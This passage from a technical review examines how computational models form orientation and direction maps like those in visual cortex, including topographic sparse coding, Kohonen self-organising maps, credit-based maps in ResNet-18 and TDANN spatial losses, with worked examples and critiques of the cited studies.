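where the columns of D are the basis functions, z holds their coefficients and P is the penalty with Gaussian weights. If each neighbourhood contains only one filter, P becomes the sum of |zⱼ| and the method reduces to ordinary sparse coding.

They trained 400 filters of 12 × 12 pixels on a wrapped 20 × 20 grid. Each neighbourhood contained 6 × 6 filters and overlapped the next by four rows or columns, so there were 100 neighbourhoods and each filter belonged to nine of them. Most of the filters became localised edge detectors, and neighbouring filters had similar positions, orientations and scales. Enlarging the neighbourhoods made the filters within each one more alike, and increasing the overlap made the filters change more smoothly across the grid.

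The filters also depend on the penalty's strength, λ. When λ is very large, the model has to rebuild each patch from a few filters, and these become less localised. When λ is very small, almost any set of filters is good enough, and the filters look random.

Finding the best z for every patch is slow, so Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also trained a single layer of filters to predict it directly. That layer learned the same map. Its pooled outputs changed less than those of an unpooled version when a patch shifted. In recognition tests, the pooled outputs matched or beat SIFT, a widely used hand-designed description of image patches. These results are weak evidence that the map itself is useful, because the advantage could come from the pooling alone.

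### Position on the grid and position in the image

The grids in these patch-based models follow the layout of the visual scene less closely than V1 does. Martinez-Garcia, Martinez and Malo (2017) argue in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis reveals random scrambling of orientation in visual space* that this disqualifies them as models of cortical maps.

They trained the method on patches covering 0.64° to 8° of the visual field, then plotted each filter at the centre of its receptive field in the image instead of at its place on the grid. The smooth map disappeared, and filters with unrelated orientations lay side by side. To test for clusters of similar orientations, they compared the centres of the filters in each orientation band with 10,000 random scatters of points. In most cases, the centres were spread significantly more evenly than the random points, whereas clustering would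 have made them less even.

Despite this criticism, orientation does vary smoothly across the grid, because pooling brought similar orientations together. But the penalty depends only on which filters respond together, so it does not make a step to the right on the grid correspond to a step in any direction across the image. The grid is therefore a poor model of a stretch of cortex that spans several receptive fields.

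Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Emergence of Complex-Like Cells in a Temporal Product Network*, had already built a network in which the two kinds of position are linked. The network is locally connected, and its units form a regular grid over the image, with each unit directly above the patch that provides its input. The group-sparsity penalty pools over neighbours on this grid, with Gaussian weights that fall off with distance.

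In one version, the weights repeat every 20 pixels across the image, which saves training time. Neighbouring units came to prefer similar orientations and frequencies, with pinwheels at several points. Gregor and LeCun attribute the pinwheels to the topology of a repeating grid, which they believe rules out smooth change everywhere. But this topology alone does not require pinwheels, since parallel stripes can repeat without a break. It does require equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise pinwheels if the repeating sheet has no other breaks.

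Their other version has no repetition. It has one unit for each pixel of a 100 × 100 image, and each unit receives input from a 20 × 20 patch, so the sheet is five receptive fields wide. After training, the map of preferred orientation had irregularly scattered pinwheels joined by smooth regions. Gregor and LeCun say it very much resembles published maps of monkey cortex, but they compared them by eye and didn't measure column spacing or pinwheel density. Since units 20 pixels apart receive input from patches that don't overlap, this sheet cannot have the large-scale scrambling that Martinez-Garcia and colleagues found, though some scatter within a patch is still possible.

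### Sparse Deep Predictive Coding

The models described so far pool over filters by design, so they cannot show whether other kinds of pooling would also produce a map. *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity across species* (Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues, 2022) compares several kinds of pooling in one convolutional model, Sparse Deep Predictive Coding.

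The model has two layers. The first reconstructs the image x from responses γ₁, and the second reconstructs the pooled first-layer responses p(γ₁) from its own responses γ₂. Training minimises

½‖x − W₁ᵀγ₁‖² + ½‖p(γ₁) − W₂ᵀγ₂‖² + λ₁ Σ|γ₁| + λ₂ Σ|γ₂|

The penalties are the ordinary ones, which ignore a filter's position on the grid. Only the pooling function p depends on the grid, and it passes on the largest response in each pool. Pooling over positions takes the maximum over 2 × 2 image positions within one channel. Pooling over channels takes the maximum over neighbouring channels at one image position, either four in a row on a ring or 2 × 2 on a wrapped grid.

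Boutin and colleagues trained the model on unlabelled grey-scale photographs, with first-layer filters of 7 × 7 pixels. They tried six sizes for each layer, from 36 to 121 filters, which gave 36 networks for each kind of pooling. They classed a second-layer unit as complex if its response to a drifting grating varied little with phase.

| Pooling | Orientation map | Phase map | Complex units in the second layer |
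|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only | No | No | Up to 60% |
| Channels on a grid only | Yes | Yes | About 0% |
| Positions and channels on a ring | Yes | No | Up to 100% |
| Positions and channels on a grid | Yes | No | Many, but fewer with more than 64 first-layer filters |

Pooling over positions alone produced no orientation map, as the permutation argument predicts, because it leaves the channels interchangeable. Every variant that pools over channels produced a map, but only those that also pool over positions had the disordered phases found in V1.

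The map disappeared when Boutin and colleagues removed the feedback from the second layer to the first. Without feedback, the first layer does ordinary sparse coding, and the pooling that follows cannot influence its filters. They suggest that the map is the arrangement that lets the second layer predict the pooled responses with the least error.

Complex cells can also occur without an orientation map. Mice have complex cells, but their preferred orientations have a salt-and-pepper arrangement, and pooling over positions alone reproduces this combination. The model predicts fewer complex cells in animals without maps, which fits recordings from mice and rabbits. Squirrels are an exception, because they have no map but about as many complex cells as other mammals.

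Boutin and colleagues used a local homogeneity index to find pinwheels. The index adds up one arrow for each nearby filter, giving closer filters more weight. Each arrow points at twice the filter's preferred orientation, as in the calculation of a cell's preference. The index is 1 where all the neighbours have the same preferred orientation and 0 where their arrows cancel. The team counted a pinwheel wherever the index reached a local minimum below 0.2.

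By this count, networks with 36 and 121 first-layer filters had similar numbers of pinwheels. Boutin and colleagues also found no trend in pinwheel density, which they calculated per column. They estimated column size from the average tuning width. Both results can hold only if a column takes up more filters on a larger sheet. Boutin and colleagues compare their findings with the constant pinwheel density reported across species, but at a constant density a larger V1 has more pinwheels, not the same number.

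The count is also open to question. With the weighting they used, a random layout would have an average index of about 0.25, and roughly 40% of its positions would fall below 0.2. A low value therefore indicates a pinwheel only if the surrounding map is smooth and the orientations turn once around the point. In the variant that arranges channels in a ring, no path goes around a point, so the "pinwheels" must be abrupt changes in orientation.

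The link between a filter's place in the map and its tuning width is better evidence of a resemblance to the cortex, because the objective does not refer to tuning width. Filters near pinwheels had broader orientation tuning than filters in uniform regions, as neurons do in some V1 recordings. With pooling over both positions and a grid of channels, the link was significant (p < 0.01) in all networks with at least 64 first-layer filters. In the other two variants with maps, it was significant in only a few networks.

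### Labels and built-in neighbourhoods

None of these models needed labels to form a map. The statistics of photographs were enough to determine that neighbours should share an orientation and differ in phase, since no term in any of the objectives refers to either property. (Labels do not prevent a map either, and supervised networks can form one when each filter is averaged with its neighbours.)

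However, the designer of every model chose the grid and the neighbourhoods before training, so the images did not determine that filters would have neighbours. Where the pooling did not join different filters, or joined too few, the map was absent or weak. The scale of the map also depends on the chosen neighbourhoods. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) reports that larger pooling neighbourhoods make preferred orientation change more gradually across the grid, so a realistic column spacing in such a model could simply result from a well-chosen neighbourhood size.

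The same penalty can impose arrangements unrelated to the cortex. *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) reproduced the topographic maps with 400 filters and neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 or 4 × 4. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) concludes from related experiments that the learned patterns can organise themselves to fit an arbitrary structure, so the method produces a two-dimensional map when the designer supplies a two-dimensional grid.

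A stronger model would learn which filters to pool. In 2001, Hyvärinen and colleagues left estimating neighbourhoods from data to future work, and in 2022 Boutin and colleagues were still proposing learned pooling as a next step.

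## Maps from competition between filters

Filters can also form a map by competing. For each stimulus, one unit wins, and the units near it on the sheet learn along with it. The idea began in the 1970s as a theory of how the cortex develops.

### Von der Malsburg's model

Von der Malsburg (1973), in *Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex*, simulated a small sheet of cortex with 169 excitatory and 169 inhibitory cells. Each excitatory cell received input from all 19 cells of a model retina, through connections with random initial strengths. The stimuli were nine bars at different angles, and each bar switched on seven retinal cells.

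Excitatory cells excited their immediate neighbours, and inhibitory cells suppressed excitatory cells slightly farther away. These connections within the sheet never changed, and they tended to group the active cells into small clusters. After each bar, every connection from an active retinal cell to a firing cortical cell grew stronger. The model then rescaled each cell's retinal connections to keep their sum constant, so a cell that became more sensitive to one bar lost sensitivity to others.

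Cells in a cluster fire together, so they learn to respond to the same bar. Bars at similar angles stimulate some of the same retinal cells and tend to activate overlapping clusters, so neighbouring cells come to respond to similar angles.

Before training, 87 of the 169 excitatory cells responded to a single range of angles, 70 to two or more separate ranges and 12 to none. After 100 rounds of training, 147 responded to a single range, 1 to two or more and 21 to none. Neighbouring cells mostly preferred similar angles, and along some rows the preferred angle rotated steadily, as in Hubel and Wiesel's electrode tracks. Von der Malsburg judged this order by eye, on a sheet only 15 cells across.

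### Kohonen's algorithm

Von der Malsburg's program needed 20 steps of calculation to find the sheet's response to each bar. Kohonen (1982), in *Self-Organized Formation of Topologically Correct Feature Maps*, used the shortcut of finding the unit with the strongest response and treating it and its neighbours as the active cluster. *Kohonen's Network Model*, a textbook chapter, justifies the shortcut for a simple case. In a row of units that excite their near neighbours and strongly inhibit all the others, activity can only form a single cluster of adjacent units.

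In its usual form, the self-organising map gives each unit r on the sheet a list of weights wᵣ, which starts out random, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stimulus v at random.
2. Find the winner c, the unit whose weights are closest to v.
3. Move the weights of every unit towards the stimulus: wᵣ ← wᵣ + ε h(r, c)(v − wᵣ).
4. Reduce the step size ε and the neighbourhood width σ slightly.

The neighbourhood function is h(r, c) = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between r and c on the sheet. It equals 1 at the winner and falls towards zero as d grows.

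As an example, let each unit's weights be an arrow like the one used to measure a preferred orientation. The arrow points at twice the preferred angle, and its length gives the selectivity. The stimulus is a bar at 45°, so v = (0, 1). With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, three units in a row change as follows:

| Unit | Distance from winner | Fraction of the way moved | Weights before | Weights after | Preferred orientation |
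|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (winner) | 0 | 0.50 | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.30, 0.90) | 26.6° → 35.8° |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.70, 0.30) | 0° → 11.8° |
| C | 2 | 0.07 | (0.00, −1.00) | (0.00, −0.86) | 135° → 135° |

Unit A wins because its weights are closest to the stimulus, at a distance of 0.63, compared with 1.41 for B and 2 for C. Unit B turns towards 45° only because it sits next to A. Unit C prefers the perpendicular orientation, so the pull shortens its arrow without turning it. Later in training, when σ has shrunk to 0.5, B would move only 7% of the way to the stimulus even with the same ε, and C would hardly move.

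Order spreads across the sheet because the neighbourhoods overlap, as in the pooling models. Kohonen argues that the changes to individual units are compatible only if the whole sheet becomes ordered.

The neighbourhood starts wide to set the map's coarse layout, then narrows so that nearby units can specialise. When Kohonen extended the update beyond the eight nearest neighbours to include the next 16 units, the map formed faster and more reliably, but the final result was perhaps not as good. If ε and σ shrink too quickly, the weights can freeze before the map is finished.

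Even simple maps can contain mistakes. Kohonen trained a row of ten units on tones of random frequency. In one run the preferred frequencies fell steadily from one end to the other. In another they rose through the first nine units, but the tenth was out of order.

### Pinwheels on a folded sheet

To model V1, researchers often describe each unit by its tuning instead of by a filter. Two numbers give the position of its receptive field, and two more give an arrow that represents its orientation tuning. The stimuli are short bars at every position and angle.

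A bar has three parameters, two for its position and one for its angle, but the sheet has only two dimensions. If the sheet followed the visual field, with one orientation at each place, most bars would have no closely matching unit. They would keep pulling the nearest units towards them until the sheet folded. The folded sheet runs through all the orientations within each small region of the visual field. Keil and Wolf (2011), in *Coverage, Continuity and Visual Cortical Architecture*, describe this as a compromise between coverage, which requires a unit for every stimulus, and continuity, which requires neighbouring units to be alike.

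Pinwheels can form because orientation is circular. If the preferred orientation turns once through 180° along a closed loop on the sheet, the arrow, which points at twice the angle, makes one full turn. As the loop shrinks to a point, the number of turns must fall to zero if the sheet is smooth, but it cannot fall gradually because it is a whole number. It can change only where the arrow's length reaches zero and its direction is undefined, which is the centre of a pinwheel.

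On a sheet of separate units, no unit has to lie exactly at the centre of a pinwheel, so all the units around the centre can be sharply tuned, as the cells are in the cat.

This argument does not guarantee that the arrow will make a full turn around any loop. In a map of parallel stripes, the arrow turns forwards on one side of the loop and back on the other, so there is no pinwheel. The horizontal part of the arrow is typically zero along some lines on the sheet, and the vertical part is zero along others. Where a line of one kind crosses a line of the other, the whole arrow is zero. Stripes are a special case because a map without pinwheels must have no such crossings.

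Obermayer, Schulten and Blasdel make a related argument in *A comparison between a neural network model for the formation of brain maps...*: maps with pinwheels outnumber maps without them, so a random process is more likely to produce a map with pinwheels. In *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and the formation of columnar structures*, Yamagishi derives pinwheels from a theorem in topology, but has to assume that the mapping is holomorphic, a very strong form of smoothness.

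Obermayer and colleagues ran Kohonen's algorithm on a sheet of 512 × 512 units, with a fifth number for how strongly each eye drives the unit. The units' positions in the visual field were in order from the start. The finished map had pinwheels, linear zones and bands for the two eyes. The simulated and real maps agreed closely in how much they varied at each spatial frequency and in how the similarity of preferences changed with distance. The real maps came from optical images of four macaques and contained 359 pinwheels of one direction and 354 of the other. The comparison rescaled distances to each map's column spacing, so it tested the pattern but not its absolute scale.

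Another prediction is less secure. If the sheet is evenly folded, the other properties should change little in a direction where one changes a lot. Receptive field position should therefore change slowly where orientation changes fast, but the 1997 study of distortions in the cat's visual map found that position also changes fast there.

Keil and Wolf also question whether folding explains the irregular layout of real pinwheels. They studied the elastic net, a close relative of Kohonen's map that minimises a cost with separate terms for coverage and continuity. In every version that earlier studies used, the best maps were perfectly regular, with either stripes without pinwheels or a repeating grid of pinwheels. Realistic irregular maps were optimal only under extreme settings, and long-range suppression between units, rather than the compromise between coverage and continuity, made those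 maps stable. Keil and Wolf add that maps which have not finished settling can look alike under many different rules. A resemblance to the cortex is therefore weak evidence for any particular rule.

### Competition inside ResNet-18

Doshi and Konkle fitted a self-organising map to a trained network. In *Credit-Based Self Organizing Maps*, Dehghani, Qian and colleagues (2025) applied the self-organising rule during training, in every convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 learning to classify ImageNet photographs. They gave each layer's filters fixed positions on a sheet, with the first layer's 64 filters in an 8 × 8 grid.

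Each training step had two parts. Ordinary gradient descent adjusted all the weights to reduce the classification loss, L. The program also chose one winning filter c in each layer and moved the other filters towards it:

wₖ ← wₖ + α h(k, c)(w_c − wₖ)

Here α is the step size. In Kohonen's algorithm the units move towards the stimulus, but in this version they move towards the winner's weights, which spreads the winner's pattern across the sheet. The neighbourhood rule does not change the winner itself, because w_c − w_c = 0, so the winner learns only through gradient descent.

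Dehghani and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the winner:

- **By response.** The winner is the filter with the largest response, averaged over a batch of 256 images and all positions.
- **By gradient.** The winner is the filter for which ∂L/∂wₖ, the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights, has the largest magnitude.

They call the second method credit-based because the gradient shows how much a filter can affect the loss. Strictly, the gradient measures how quickly the loss would change if the filter's weights changed. A useful filter that has finished learning can have a small gradient, so the winner is not necessarily the filter that contributes most to recognition.

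Most first-layer filters became blobs of colour when winners were chosen by response, whereas most resembled Gabor functions at various orientations and spatial frequencies when winners were chosen by gradient. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that selection by response favours patterns that are common in photographs over those that help distinguish objects. They also found that the response-based winners came repeatedly from a small subset of filters, so a few patterns spread over the whole sheet.

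The averaging may also have contributed. An edge filter responds positively to some edges and negatively to others. If the average includes the negative responses, they largely cancel the positive ones, and an edge filter will seldom win. A colour filter whose weights do not sum to zero avoids this cancellation. The results could then reflect this measure of response as much as a general difference between common and useful patterns.

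Dehghani and colleagues measured the classification loss just before and after the neighbourhood update to check whether the two parts of training conflicted. The update consistently increased the loss with response-based winners, but its effect was closer to zero with gradient-based winners.

### Order on the 8 × 8 sheet

Dehghani and colleagues measured tuning by showing the networks gratings at eight orientations and eight spatial frequencies. In the ordinary ResNet-18, preferred orientation had no regular relation to position on the sheet, as the permutation argument predicts. In both self-organising networks, preferred orientation changed smoothly across the sheet, and the difference between two filters' preferred orientations grew roughly in proportion to the distance between them.

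Only the gradient-based network had a layout that resembled linear zones and pinwheels. The correlation between filters' responses changed smoothly with distance in both of the first two convolutional layers of that network, but only in the first layer of the response-based network. A second architecture, CORnet-S, gave similar results when the winners were chosen by gradient.

The smoothness score compares pairs of filters at different distances:

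S = (max(x) − x₀) / x₀

The paper describes x as a list of tuning similarities ordered by distance, with max(x) the highest value among the closest pairs and x₀ the lowest among the least similar pairs. If max(x) were 0.6 and x₀ were 0.2, S would be 2. Because the formula divides by x₀, S can become very large when x₀ is near zero.

Both self-organising networks scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. The response-based network scored higher than the gradient-based one, although its map looked less like the cortex. Dehghani and colleagues attribute its high score to the few patterns that dominated the sheet, since a sheet covered in near-copies changes smoothly from place to place. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a map closely resembles V1.

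The pinwheels are also hard to judge on such a small sheet. If four filters in a 2 × 2 square have random preferred orientations, there is a one in three chance that the preferred orientation makes a complete half-turn, clockwise or counterclockwise, over one trip around the square, with the shorter turn taken from each filter to the next. An 8 × 8 sheet contains 49 such squares, so a random layout would have about 16 accidental pinwheels. Smooth surroundings make a pinwheel more convincing, but a sheet eight filters wide has room for only one or two cycles of a smooth map. Dehghani and colleagues identified the pinwheels by their appearance and reported neither a count nor a column spacing.

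These pinwheels may have a simpler explanation than the folded sheet, which does not carry over directly. Every filter in a convolutional layer operates at every image position, so the sheet does not have to represent the visual field as well as orientation. On a small sheet with open edges, a single pinwheel includes every orientation and keeps neighbours similar. In the earlier comparison of 8 × 8 layouts, neighbours differed less on average in the pinwheel than in any of the striped maps.

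### The cost in accuracy

All the topographic networks recognised fewer images than an ordinary ResNet-18. Dehghani and colleagues report a decline of 11% with gradient-based winners and 27% with response-based winners. They also report a 26% decline for a topographic deep artificial neural network, which uses a spatial loss based on responses.

They do not say whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the ordinary network's accuracy. A standard ResNet-18 puts about 70% of ImageNet validation images in the right class, so the two readings give quite different results:

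| Network | Reported decline | Accuracy if in percentage points | Accuracy if relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based winners | 11% | 59% | 62% |
| Response-based winners | 27% | 43% | 51% |
| Spatial loss based on responses | 26% | 44% | 52% |

The drops in accuracy are more likely to be in percentage points. Elsewhere in the paper, Dehghani and colleagues say that earlier topographic networks lost 15–37% of their accuracy in relative terms. A fall of 26 points from 70% is a relative loss of 37%, the top of that range. On this reading, the gradient-based network lost about 16% of its accuracy.

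The loss must come from what the filters learned. The finished network is an ordinary ResNet-18, so the positions of its filters don't affect its output.

### Smoothness imposed by the rule

The neighbourhood rule makes the map smooth by moving the weights of nearby filters together, so the smoothness is not evidence about object recognition. The pull is strong at first. For the 64 filters of the first layer, σ starts at 8, the full width of the sheet. If the winner is in one corner, the filter in the opposite corner still has a neighbourhood value of 0.47. With α = 0.08, the lower of the paper's two starting values, that filter moves almost 4% of the way to the winner in a single step.

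Both α and σ then shrink exponentially, which lets the filters diverge again. The final map is therefore a balance between copying and gradient descent, and depends on the designer's choice of schedule. Dehghani and colleagues tried several decay rates and matched the schedules of their two main networks, so the schedule cannot explain the contrast between colour blobs and Gabor-like filters.

There is no proof that this training converges, and Dehghani and colleagues say they know of none even for Kohonen's original map in more than one dimension. A proof is difficult partly because the self-organising map does not minimise any cost function, as *Contrastive Topographic Models* notes, so no single quantity has to fall as the map improves. Training was stable in practice, but the shrinking step size would eventually stop the neighbourhood updates whether or not the map was well arranged.

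Choosing winners at random would help separate the effect of copying from the effect of the gradient. Dehghani and Bashivan (2023) included a network with random winners in an earlier conference abstract, *Credit-based self-organization yields cortex-like topography in deep convolutional networks*. They report that clusters of filters selective for object categories appeared with different variants of the rule, and were more brain-like with gradient-based winners. This suggests that the neighbourhood rule can produce clusters without a special choice of winner. The abstract gives no results for orientation in the first layer, so it is unclear whether random winners would also produce pinwheels there.

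## Maps from similar responses in neighbouring units

Dehghani and colleagues made neighbouring filters similar by copying part of one filter's weights into the others. A network can also form a map without copying if its training objective includes a spatial loss, which is a penalty that depends on how similarly neighbouring units on the model sheet respond. The best-known model of this kind is the topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN), which Eshed Margalit and colleagues published in 2024.

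Ramachandran's *Neuroscientists use AI to simulate how the brain makes sense*, a news report from the Stanford institute behind the work, describes a network trained on natural images and required to make nearby units on a two-dimensional sheet respond similarly. After training, the layers that model V1 had pinwheels, and the layers that model ventral temporal cortex, much later in the visual pathway, had clusters of units for categories such as faces and places.

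Each filter had one place on the 8 × 8 sheet of Dehghani and colleagues, whereas in a TDANN each unit has its own. A filter has one unit at every image position. These units all prefer the same orientation because they share their weights, but units from other channels can lie between them on the sheet. A sheet made from a convolutional layer can therefore hold an orientation map, provided that some process places units with similar preferred orientations next to each other.

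### From wiring length to similar responses

The loss is based on Hubel's explanation for columns, that packing cells with related tuning together saves wiring. An early version appeared in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (Lee and DiCarlo, 2019). They reasoned that the more similarly two units respond, the closer together they should sit to keep the wiring short, so they used similarity of responses as a stand-in for wiring length and did not measure any connections.

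Lee and DiCarlo gave the units in AlexNet's first fully connected layer random positions on a sheet. While training the network on ImageNet, they penalised it when the similarity between units departed from a target curve for how similarity should fall with distance. The curve came from recordings in macaque inferior temporal cortex, which responds to whole objects. Face-selective units formed clusters, and the proportion of such units fell with distance from a cluster's centre much as it does in the macaque. Lee and DiCarlo did not look for an orientation map.

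The later model also uses similar responses in neighbouring units as a stand-in for short wires. Ramachandran describes its second ingredient as spatial constraints on connections, but the loss includes only responses and distances. A match between the model's map and the cortex therefore supports the wiring explanation only to the extent that similar responses go with short wires.

### The spatial loss

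Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, retrained the TDANN to help choose sites for electrical stimulation in macaque inferior temporal cortex, and they describe the calculation step by step. For each layer and each batch of images, the program samples small neighbourhoods on the sheet and picks pairs of units inside them. For units i and j it calculates two numbers. The first, rᵢⱼ, is the correlation between their responses across the images. The second depends only on the distance dᵢⱼ between them on the sheet:

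Dᵢⱼ = 1 / (dᵢⱼ + 1)

D is 1 for two units at the same spot and falls towards zero as they move apart. The spatial loss compares the full list of r values with the full list of D values:

L_spatial = (1 − corr(r, D)) / 2

The spatial loss is 0 when similarity and D are perfectly correlated, 0.5 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are perfectly anticorrelated. Training minimises the task loss plus α times the sum of the spatial losses across layers.

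Take three units in a row, with A at 0 mm, B at 1 mm and C at 4 mm:

| Pair | Correlation of responses (r) | Distance (mm) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.25 |
| A and C | −0.1 | 4 | 0.20 |

The correlation between the r and D columns is 0.98, so the loss is about 0.01. If B and C swap positions, the responses stay the same but the D values become 0.20, 0.25 and 0.50. The correlation drops to −0.85 and the loss rises to 0.92.

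A low loss requires only that neighbours be more similar than units farther apart, not that they be very similar. Correlations of 0.98, 0.92 and 0.89 would give the same loss as those in the table, because adding a constant to every r, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves corr(r, D) unchanged. So a sheet of units with nearly identical tuning can have a low loss, as long as the small differences between them grow with distance.

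Values of α are hard to compare between models. Mehrer and colleagues leave out the division by two, so their α of 0.25 puts as much weight on corr(r, D) as an α of 0.5 does in the halved version. The task losses also differ between models. One later model uses a weight of 50 and still has pinwheels, while another loses its map at 2.5.

### The conflict with shared weights

In Lee and DiCarlo's fully connected layer, every unit had its own weights, so it could adapt to its neighbours. A unit in a convolutional layer cannot do this independently, because it shares its weights with every other copy of its filter. Suppose the copies of a vertical-edge filter lie at random places on the sheet. Turning the filter clockwise would reduce the loss in one neighbourhood, and turning it anticlockwise would reduce the loss in another, but all the copies must turn the same way.

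If the positions are random, distance on the sheet is unrelated to which channels two units belong to, so the correlation between r and D stays near zero and the loss stays near 0.5 whatever the filters are. If the positions roughly follow the layout of the image, the loss is somewhat lower because nearby units receive input from overlapping patches, but this does not arrange the units by orientation.

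Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization*, call direct optimisation of a layer with shared weights highly unstable. Their remedy, which builds on the TDANN, has six steps:

1. Train the network on the task alone.
2. Give each unit a starting position that roughly follows the layout of the image.
3. Swap the positions of units, keeping a swap only if it lowers the spatial loss.
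4. Freeze the positions.
5. Reset all the weights to random values.
6. Train the network again, this time on the task and the spatial loss together.

In the example, the third step swaps B and C. This changes only their coordinates, not any filter or response. Gu and colleagues ran 10,000 iterations of swapping across 20 neighbourhoods.

The arrangement is still useful after the fifth step has erased the filters it was based on, because the positions record which channels are neighbours. If channels 7 and 50 had similar tuning in the first network, the swaps placed units of channel 7 close to units of channel 50 all over the sheet. After the reset, neither channel has its old tuning, but their units are still side by side everywhere. Making the two filters alike now lowers the loss in many neighbourhoods at once. As in the pooling models, the channels are no longer interchangeable.

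The starting positions also help explain why such a map repeats. Gu and colleagues assign 100,352 units and 1,180 mm² of sheet to the layers that stand for V1. A standard ResNet-18 has 128 channels on a 28 × 28 grid of positions at this depth, which gives the same number of units. Each image position therefore has about 1.5 mm² of sheet, which initially holds roughly one unit from every channel. As a result, the full set of filter orientations repeats a little more than a millimetre away. Swapping units can bring copies of one filter together and stretch the pattern, but only within a neighbourhood. The column spacing therefore depends partly on the sheet area the designer chose.

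### The share of the arrangement in the final map

Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, call the method a hybrid because the positions come from a trained network and then stay fixed during the training that is supposed to produce the map. The swaps may therefore create the map, with the second training only filling it in.

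The swaps alone are not sufficient. When Gu and colleagues set α to 0, which removes the spatial loss from the final training, the map broke into fragments. The permutation argument predicts this if the network kept the arranged positions, as the procedure implies, because nothing in the final training makes the new filters fit an arrangement based on the old ones. The spatial loss alone does not seem to be sufficient either. Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2025) built a version with spiking units, and state in *TDSNNs* that a network whose units start at random positions needs the swapping stage to become topographic.

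Both stages are therefore necessary, but it is unclear how much of the layout depends on the second training. Some of it is probably inherited from the first network. For example, four groups of channels around a point on the sheet might have preferred 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° in the first network. After the reset, each group still borders the same two others. If the new filters also cover all orientations and neighbours remain similar, the preferred orientations are likely to progress around that point in the same or the opposite order. The pinwheel would then be in the same place, with new angles. The second training could instead make these channels vary in another property, such as spatial frequency or colour.

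Training several networks with the same frozen positions but different random weights would separate the effect of the arrangement from that of training. Pinwheels should form in the same places in every network if the arrangement determines their locations, and in different places if training does. Comparing the map just before the reset with the final one would also help separate the two effects. Gu and colleagues report neither comparison.

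Zhou and colleagues swapped their units into place according to the first network's responses to gratings, and later used gratings again to reveal the orientation map. The reset prevents the first set of tuning curves from carrying over directly, but the sheet had already been organised around the properties that gratings test. Arranging the units by their responses to photographs would make the later grating test more independent.

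In Gu and colleagues' model, the arrangement of units depends on experience, because the first network learned from videos for 200 passes through the data before any unit moved. They nonetheless describe the arrangement as independent of experience and compare it to the rough order that spontaneous waves of retinal activity create before birth. The comparison would be closer if the swaps used an untrained network or simulated retinal waves.

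Truong and Hasson also object to the loss itself. They argue that a loss tying similarity to distance for every pair of units pushes distant units towards different tuning, so successful training guarantees local clusters and calling them emergent is misleading. The TDANN, however, compares pairs only within sampled neighbourhoods, so it does not penalise similar clusters that are far apart. The objection still holds within a neighbourhood, so smooth change across the sheet is poor evidence for the theory behind the model.

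Checking which properties vary smoothly is a better test, because the loss does not determine them. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* applied this test to the last layer of five self-supervised TDANNs. The networks reproduced the division between animals and inanimate objects in human ventral visual cortex, but not the layout in the lateral part, which follows how objects relate to action. A similar test for V1 would check whether orientation, spatial frequency and colour have the same arrangement relative to one another as in the cortex.

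Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, point out another problem, which remains however the units get their positions. Models that place convolutional units on a grid still depend on weight sharing, but no known process copies a change in one neuron's connections to other neurons across the cortex. Their own model gives each unit separate weights and penalises differences between neighbouring units' weights rather than between their responses.

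### Training task and α in V1-like layers

The original TDANN learned without labels by a method called SimCLR, which compares altered versions of photographs, as the networks of Torralba and Weiss did. Margalit told Ramachandran that the team had not expected this choice to affect the models' accuracy so much, and that "you really need to get the training task of the network right" to model the brain well. Margalit was talking about the whole model, so the remark does not show how much self-supervision improves the orientation map.

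Pinwheels, at least, do not depend on the training task. Mehrer and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 using SimCLR and α = 0.25, and reported orientation maps with pinwheels in its early layers. Zhou and colleagues trained their network to classify labelled ImageNet photographs and also found pinwheels. Because the two networks differ in many other ways, comparing their maps cannot show which task produces more realistic ones.

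Zhou and colleagues found that the smoothness of the orientation map in a V1-like layer rose from 0.57 to 0.76 as they went from no spatial loss to a strong one. The layer was Layer 2.0, which in the usual numbering is the third of the network's eight residual blocks. Its output comes from the seventh convolutional layer, so the map doesn't show how the first-layer filters are arranged. Using a later layer is reasonable, since intermediate layers also predict V1 responses best, but it means that the familiar pictures of Gabor-like filters and the TDANN's orientation maps come from different layers.

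### A map of motion direction

Gu and colleagues give the most detailed account of what happens as α changes, though for another visual area and another property. They modelled the middle temporal area (MT), where most cells respond to movement in a particular direction. They trained a ResNet-18 with filters that extend over time as well as space on short videos of human actions. The training was again self-supervised, with a task in which the network had to recognise that two clips came from the same video.

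They took layer 7 as the counterpart of MT. Judging by its 50,176 units, this is the sixth of eight residual blocks, well beyond the layers they assigned to V1. To map it, they presented gratings drifting in 16 directions and averaged each unit's response over time. An orientation repeats after 180° but a direction only after 360°, so the preferred direction makes a full turn around a pinwheel in this map, instead of the half-turn found in an orientation map.

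At α = 0 the map was fragmented and full of pinwheels, which arise by chance in any disordered map. At α = 0.5 most of them had disappeared and the map had smooth patches, with 24 pinwheels in a 4 mm² square. At α = 1.25 the map fragmented again, and at α = 2.5 it became uniform, with essentially no pinwheels.

The uniform sheet can have a low spatial loss because the loss depends only on relative similarity. All the units can prefer one direction while the remaining differences between their responses grow with distance. At lower values of α, the video task prevents this by requiring the network to distinguish different movements. Gu and colleagues attribute the disorder at α = 1.25 to an especially sharp conflict between the two objectives. They report no repeated runs at that value, so the disorder could also be an accident of one training run.

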